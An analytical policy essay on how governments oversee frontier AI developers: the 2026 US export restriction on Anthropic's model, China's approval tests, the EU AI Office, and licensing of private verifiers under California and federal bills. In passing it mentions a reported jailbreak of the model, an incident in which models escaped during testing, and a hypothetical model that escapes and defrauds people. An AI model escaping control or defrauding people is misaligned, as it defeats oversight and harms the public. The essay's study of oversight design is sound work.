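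### Promotion, litigation and a tip from an investor

The June order opens with praise for the administration's refusal to "stifle" the industry. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists American leadership in AI among the order's aims. According to Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 in order to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Since July 2025, government policy has also been to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from hardware to models, according to VOA.

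A duty to promote an industry usually makes an authority too lenient, so it does not explain why Commerce shut down one of the country's leading models and cut off users in allied countries, which may have made them wary of relying on American AI. It may better explain the quick reversal. Rozenshtein noted that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American industry.

Critics have pointed to the government's conflict with Anthropic as a possible explanation. Since February the Defense Department had been trying to have the company designated a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over a contract for classified work, and Anthropic was contesting this in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. A licensing authority should not decide on a company's main product while another part of the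 same government is fighting that company in court, or should at least have someone independent check the decision.

Other evidence suggests that the government was not punishing Anthropic. Commerce, not the Pentagon, made the decision. The government also asked for limits on GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had signed its own contract for classified work with the Defense Department. And if the government had wanted to punish Anthropic, it could have kept the controls for longer than 18 days. Hegseth's satisfaction shows that there was hostility within the administration, but not that it caused the letter.

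Amazon's part is harder to interpret. According to CNN, Amazon was the trusted partner that reported the jailbreak. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024, provides much of the company's computing power and sells its models to cloud customers. It stood to lose money from the shutdown, which makes its warning more believable. But Amazon also develops competing models, and its cloud business would suffer if a model it sold enabled a serious attack. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks. Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call".

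The other companies that called have not come forward. If some were competitors, they had an obvious interest in the result. Anyone who petitions against renewing a broadcaster's license must support the petition with sworn statements, and the station can reply. Anthropic's accusers spoke privately to officials, and the company had a few hours to respond.

### A share of the revenue from chip exports

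The Commerce bureau that restricted Fable 5 also licenses exports of AI chips, and the government has tried to take a share of the revenue from those sales. In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had issued no regulation to put this into effect. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, he set the government's share at 25%.

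The government could not easily collect the money, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for considering a licence application. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and would pass through the United States for testing on the way to China, so the government could collect its share as an import duty.

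Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips by May 2026. If the companies sold them all at, say, $30,000 each, sales would total $26.4 billion and the government's quarter would be $6.6 billion. The government's actual income from these approvals has probably been close to nothing, because none of the chips had shipped by that May and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China, as Lau and colleagues report.

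Even so, the arrangement gives the government a financial reason to approve exports that it once refused on security grounds. The Minerals Management Service had the same conflict over oil royalties, but drilling leases were meant to raise money. Export licences are meant to keep dangerous goods from adversaries, and paying the treasury does not make the chips less useful to the Chinese army.

Officials have sometimes resisted the industry's influence and sometimes given in to it. On 16 November Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. A week later, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump personally lobbied its directors. AFP had reported in October that Huang was advising the president on AI.

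### China's security assessment and filing system

China has the clearest system of approval before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials have applied this to public chatbots generally. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the system and can turn companies away, so in practice the filing works as a licence.

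A company first tests its service, or hires someone to test it, and submits the results to the CAC's provincial office. That office reviews them and can run its own tests before the national office decides. A business that builds a product on a model already on the CAC's list goes through a simpler local registration. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally, so they would not apply to an incident like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, when models escaped during testing.

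China's criteria are unusually exact. A 2024 technical standard, since developed into a national standard, requires the company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

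A sample of 1,000 is large enough for the 90% rule to work well. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 88% would pass only about one time in 40. But the test mostly measures what a model says. The standard lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power or damages the country's image, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of privacy. It mentions malicious software and biological weapons as longer-term concerns but sets no pass mark for those abilities, so a model could pass comfortably and still pose the kind of danger that worried the American government about Mythos.

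The CAC had approved 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and local offices had registered another 105 products. By the end of March 2025 the national total was 346. An average of four or five approvals a week in 2024 suggests that the system does not hold back the industry much. However, the CAC publishes only the names of services that pass, so the refusal rate is unknown.

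Approvals under the measures have no fixed term. The authorities can order a company to suspend its service for a violation, and the company must update its filing when the service changes. China therefore has strict entry criteria but no periodic review of the developer. An authority concerned mainly with conduct over time would want the reverse.

The Chinese state also wants the industry to grow. The measures give equal weight to development and security. Seven agencies, including the economic planning commission and the industry ministry, jointly issued them. The final text was milder than the draft. A government plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. An official who delayed a leading company's chatbot would be working against that target.

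The CAC, though, probably cares more about political control than about promoting AI. It was a censor long before it assessed AI models, and a target for promoting AI use gives it little reason to tolerate criticism of the Communist Party. China's government firmly controls what models may say and wants everyone to use them, but neither aim requires close attention to dangerous technical abilities.

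### The European Commission and its AI Office

The European Union lets companies release AI models without a license or prior approval. Under its AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of finding that a model meets the threshold for "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training uses more than 10^25 computing operations. The company must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

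The Commission can intervene after a model is released. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of the model, and require the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, these enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

A published EU law sets out the Commission's powers and the grounds for using them, and a company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. The American procedure lacked both in June. The Commission can begin with a "structured dialogue" and make a company's promises legally binding. If Anthropic had made its June promises in Europe, the Commission could have fined it for breaking them.

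The disadvantage is that a dangerous model may already be in use while the Commission gathers evidence and consults the company. If the developer has released the weights, a recall cannot retrieve downloaded copies. The American government took Fable 5 offline within a day of seeing Amazon's report, which would have been hard under a procedure with more safeguards.

The AI Office enforces these rules for the Commission and also promotes AI. The Commission set it up in 2024 inside its digital policy department. Some of its units handle compliance and safety, while others encourage businesses to use AI and support "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to publicly funded supercomputers. Both groups of units report to the same senior officials, much as America's drilling and safety bureaus both reported to the Interior Secretary after 2010.

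The double role has practical advantages, since technical experts are scarce and people who help companies to use AI may learn things that an inspector would miss. Unequal treatment is a likelier danger than leniency towards everyone. Most of the models above the threshold come from American and Chinese companies, while the promotional work is largely for European ones, so the office could be lenient with a promising European developer and strict with its foreign competitors.

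American pressure, however, could discourage the AI Office from recalling a model. CAISI's duty to resist burdensome foreign regulation is aimed at laws like this one, and recalling an American model could start a trade dispute. The AI Office would then have to weigh its safety case against the Commission's wish to avoid new tariffs and keep European businesses supplied with the best models.

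## Licensing private verifiers of AI developers

A government can license the private organisations that check AI developers instead of licensing the developers themselves. American bills call these verifiers independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under this system, the licensing authority needs enough expertise to judge a verifier's methods, but not enough to examine every new model itself. It also never has to close a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because it can revoke only the licences of verifiers, which are much smaller firms.

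Licensing private verifiers adds a stage at which checking can fail. The verifier has to find and report the developer's faults, and the authority has to notice if the verifier doesn't. Verifiers would be separate companies, unlike the Boeing employees who inspect aircraft for the FAA, but under the main American measures a developer would still choose and pay its own verifier.

### Regulatory markets and the opt-in shield

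The idea owes most to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they proposed that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators that can achieve them, and require AI companies to buy regulation from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete for clients, and the government would check their results.

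Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, names Hadfield and Clark's paper among his main inspirations but makes participation voluntary for developers. A government commission would license several private bodies that had shown technical skill and independence from industry, and each would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer that chose one of these bodies, met its standards and submitted to a yearly audit could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

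The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its private body withdrew the certificate. The protection would cover only misuse. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud someone, the victim could not sue the developer. But Ball thinks the developer should probably be liable if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people by itself.

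He compares AI developers with telephone and electricity companies, which people cannot sue over their customers' crimes. He also fears that judges and juries with no expertise would otherwise set the first AI safety standards through individual lawsuits. Victims of misuse could lose out under this arrangement, because the criminal may have no money to compensate them. It is also unclear which developers would join. A careless developer has more lawsuits to fear, but it would have to spend more to qualify. If developers expect courts to dismiss such cases anyway, the protection is worth little to any of them.

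### California's two laws

California's SB 813 was close to Ball's proposal when it was introduced in 2025. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, and California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. The first version would have had the state's Attorney General designate private regulators for three-year renewable terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). It also included a legal presumption that might have protected certified developers in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026). Legislators removed both provisions and later dropped a state commission that was still in the version analysed in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*.

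Governor Gavin Newsom signed the reduced bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer might still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers, but the law lacks the strong incentive in Ball's design.

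The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The state's Government Operations Agency then has a year to write the criteria for designating verifiers, so none existed in December 2026.

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law without first registering with the same agency. To register, an auditor must describe its services, qualifications and procedures and pay a yearly fee. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem.

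Each of the two laws in effect provides half of a licensing system. SB 813 makes the state's designation depend on a test of expertise, but a verifier that fails can keep working without the designation. AB 1405 has no entry examination, though it allows an auditor to be barred from compliance audits.

AB 1405 is the more detailed law on conflicts of interest. An auditor may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not audit its own work. It may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client on the same matters in the past 12 months. The auditor's staff may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. Earlier versions also barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule. Staff who hope to work for a developer can therefore audit it leniently and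 apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms can satisfy the law's independence rules by following their profession's existing standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. These standards are well developed, but they come from a profession in which clients also choose and pay their auditors.

Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, with audits starting in 2028. MLex (2026) expected other states to follow California in 2027 because federal legislation had stalled.

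### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment on 4 June 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The draft would have the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, license verifiers. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to hire one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that a verifier would check whether the developer complied with the law and assess whether its safety measures were adequate.

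ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee. In late July, the draft's two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. It will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

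The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a licence for verifiers who judge whether a developer's safety framework is good enough, but not for auditors who check whether the developer follows it. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and earned over $50 million must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows its own published framework. A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and earned over $5 billion must also hire a licensed verifier. Only the few largest companies would meet the second test.

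To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan covering its tests, staff and subcontractors, and how it would correct a developer's faults and keep its methods up to date. The licensing authority, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

The bill sets no term for the licence, although the Under Secretary could probably add one by regulation. Instead, it requires revocation if the Under Secretary makes certain findings, including that technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. That is a sensible ground for revocation because methods in this field age quickly. But without a renewal date to force a review, the Under Secretary might never examine the methods and so never find that they are obsolete.

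| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a checker qualifies | Expertise, staff, independence, management of conflicts | Registers and describes its methods | Licence from CAISI | Independence and an adequate plan |
| How long approval lasts | No term; yearly report | Yearly fee | No term in the summary | No term |
| Grounds for removal | Agency to weigh conflicts, false statements, poor standards, weak cybersecurity | Any violation, after notice | Lost independence, obsolete methods, non-compliance | Misleading plan, lost independence, obsolete methods, failed models, other breaches |
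| Who pays the checker | Client may, at market rates | Client may, at a reasonable rate | Developer hires it | Developer hires it |
| Barred ties | Control by the client; pay that depends on results | Impairing interests, self-review, job-seeking during the audit | Loss of independence | For yearly auditors, any financial interest and pay that depends on results; for verifiers, Commerce decides |
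| If the developer does badly | Nothing automatic | Auditor suggests remedies | Verifier may refer violations to prosecutors | Must respond; emergency order if danger is imminent |
| State in December 2026 | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Law; registration required from 2029 | Discussion draft | Bill, due to expire in January 2027 |

The FRONTIER Act's statutory ban on financial ties applies to the yearly auditor, who checks whether a developer kept its own promises. Oddly, the bill leaves the details to Commerce for the verifier, who has the harder and more important job of judging whether those promises are adequate.

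The FRONTIER Act is also weak on resources. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay experts more than ordinary civil servants earn. The FRONTIER Act authorises no such sum and mentions the Under Secretary's appointment only in a definition. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, makes this complaint.

An understaffed office could also stall the system without breaking the law. The largest developers do not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client, so if the Under Secretary licenses none, those developers never have to undergo an assessment.

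The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California's two laws might survive because they regulate the verifiers. A state law that required developers to undergo safety audits would be more likely to be blocked.

### What happens to a developer that fails

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks justified it. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft the government had never seen. This is better than the arrangement at Boeing, where concerns did not leave the company.

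The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to correct any faults, and the verifier would have another week to say whether the plan was adequate. The developer would then have to send Commerce that opinion with a summary of the main findings, and publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report. It could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government.

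The bill does not fine developers for having inadequate safeguards or for rejecting the verifier's advice. Commerce could write rules requiring corrective action in some circumstances, but without them a developer could accept the embarrassment of a bad report and continue as before. Congress would be leaving the most important consequence of a bad report to a department that also promotes American exports.

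The exception is an imminent catastrophe. A verifier that foresaw one would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days, and renew the suspension for up to 90 days at a time. Disobeying could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day. The developer would get a hearing at which the Secretary carried the burden of proof. The bill also makes this the only lawful way for the executive to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised measures like the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have argued that the letter fell outside this rule because his stated concern was foreign military intelligence.

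The standard that verifiers must apply is also looser than its name suggests. "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Many people would want a safer model, particularly since the developer keeps some of the benefits and other people would bear most of the loss. The verifier would also have to estimate the benefits, and the developer, who is its client, has an incentive to be optimistic about them.

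### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors whose clients pay them comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants there. The state required these plants to hire approved private auditors, who measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

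The researchers worked with the regulator to move about half of the plants, chosen at random, to a different system for two years. Auditors were assigned to these plants at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not bargain over the price or threaten to hire someone else. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

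Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters reduced theirs the most.

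Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the difference came from the incentives more than from the auditors' characters. The experiment provides less evidence about which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced several together.

State approval had not kept these auditors honest, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies mainly on licensing. The Gujarat result also casts doubt on the rule that payment must not depend on the findings, which appears in SB 813 and, for yearly auditors, in the FRONTIER Act. A client can still put pressure on an auditor under that rule, by paying the full fee for an unwelcome report and choosing a different auditor next time.

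### Half a dozen clients

An AI verifier would depend on each client more than a pollution auditor does. If six developers share three verifiers equally, each verifier has two clients, and losing one halves its income from this work. A verifier may care more about its reputation than a little-known laboratory in Gujarat does, but what improves its reputation among developers could damage its reputation among the public.

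Central payment is the easiest part of the experiment to copy. The Commerce Department could charge each of the largest developers a compulsory fee and pay the verifiers itself, which would be very easy to administer with six payers. None of the American measures provides for central payment.

Random assignment is harder because a verifier needs months to learn how a developer's systems work, and the developer has to trust it with secrets worth billions of dollars. Frequent changes would waste that effort, and with only three verifiers a developer would soon get the same one again. But the main benefit comes from taking the choice away from the developer, which works with any number of verifiers. Commerce could, for instance, assign verifiers by lottery every three years, which would also prevent officials from sending the harshest one to a developer the president dislikes.

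Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a company that makes them. AB 1405's 12-month gap is a reasonable compromise, but a strict reading of the FRONTIER Act's "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" could leave very few qualified applicants.

Back-checks, which repeat a verifier's measurements, would need a different design in so small a market. Six developers with two reports each would produce at least 12 reports a year. If Commerce repeated one in five at random, a verifier that shaded one report a year would go undetected for about five years on average. Commerce would therefore have to repeat most of the work, or at least the most important tests in every report. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but would not require one.

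The engineers in Gujarat could also measure a chimney's emissions and compare the result with a legal limit. Parts of an AI assessment can be checked in a similar way, because a second team can run the same test on the same model, perhaps more exactly than anyone can repeat a smoke measurement. But two honest verifiers could disagree about whether a developer's framework is adequate, because that is a matter of judgement. Commerce could not fairly cut a verifier's pay for such a disagreement, so a bonus for accuracy should cover only the repeatable tests.

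Once the auditors told the truth, the plants in Gujarat had a reason to reduce their pollution, because the regulator could punish plants and even order them to close. Making reports on AI developers more honest would have less effect if the developers could ignore them.

### Would the authority keep a weak verifier?

An authority funded by licence fees loses income when it revokes a licence, much as California's school districts do when they close a charter school. The size of the problem depends on how the law sets the fees. AB 1405 caps them at the reasonable cost of running the scheme and puts them in a fund that the agency can spend only with the legislature's approval, so the agency cannot profit by registering more auditors.

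The agency could still run a deficit if it removed some auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for carrying out an earlier version of the bill. If fees had to cover $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000. Removing five bad auditors would cost the agency $500,000 a year, and it would first have to pay for investigating them. It could raise the fee for the other 45 to about $111,000, which they would dislike. With 500 auditors, the agency would lose little by removing any one of them.

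The financial incentive to keep a verifier licensed looks weaker at the federal level. The June draft would have let CAISI charge fees to both verifiers and developers, in addition to its $100 million a year from Congress. If five verifiers paid $1 million each, losing one would cost CAISI about 1% of its income. That percentage would be much larger if Congress stopped the funding after 2029.

The small number of verifiers would probably discourage revocation more than the lost fee would, because the authority would be small enough to manage without the fee. If Commerce revoked the licence of one of three verifiers, two developers would need a new verifier at once, and the remaining two verifiers might not have the staff. Commerce would then have to excuse the developers from a legal duty or accept a rushed assessment. Revoking the licence would also mean admitting that Commerce had approved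 every element of the failed verifier's plan.

It could reduce that reluctance by keeping a government team ready to take over a failed verifier's clients for a few months. CAISI already has staff who test frontier models, but the FRONTIER Act does not give them this task. The bill orders Congress's audit office, GAO, to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence, so Congress should at least learn of a shortage.

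### The race to the bottom

Developers that can choose among verifiers may choose the most lenient, as some Ohio charter schools did with their authorisers. To deter this, Ball proposes that if a verifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. He calls this a blunt instrument, and it is meant to make developers wary of sharing a lax verifier with a careless competitor.

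Suppose a lax verifier saves a developer $50 million a year and the protection is worth $1 billion to the developer. Using the lax verifier is profitable as long as the yearly chance of losing the protection is below 5%. If each client has a 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster that ends the verifier's licence, and with it every client's protection, the chance of revocation is 2% with one client, about 4% with two and about 6% with three. A third developer would therefore stay away. The rule limits how many clients a lax verifier can attract, but in a market of six developers it could still have two, a third of the market.

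The threat of revocation also weakens as the verifying body takes on more clients. With four clients, the chance of a disaster is about 8% a year, but revocation would then expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. If the commission were therefore willing to revoke after only one disaster in four, the annual chance of losing the protection would fall to 2%, and developers would be safer choosing a body that already had many clients.

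Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier that is too lenient with its clients therefore risks its own business. But the exception also gives verifiers a reason to list every fault they can imagine, and a developer that receives a long list of recommendations may miss the important ones.

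Fathom, which welcomed the bill, emphasises that the bill holds all verifiers to one public standard while letting them compete on methods. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that the bill can draw on specialists' expertise and competitive incentives without writing technical details into law. These are advantages over a statute that names particular tests, since a test can become useless within months.

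Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but the bill's immunity clause makes it harder to hold them accountable. People could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed only for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The bill gives the government's protection to verifiers, whereas Ball's paper gives it to developers that accept checks.

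Without the immunity the clause provides, few firms might apply for a licence. Under the bill, a catastrophe involves at least $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and a verifier with revenue of $50 million could neither pay for that nor easily insure against it. But a verifier that cannot be sued for carelessness has only its licence and reputation to lose, so the system relies heavily on the Under Secretary being willing to revoke licences.

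Assigning verifiers to developers, as in Gujarat, would directly stop verifiers from competing on leniency, because a lenient verifier would attract no extra clients. It would also end the market in which developers choose their verifiers, which Hadfield, Clark and Ball regard as a source of better methods. Verifiers could still compete if Commerce gave more assignments to those whose tests found problems that others had missed. They would then be trying to impress the authority, which has its own interests but, unlike the developers, does not sell the models.
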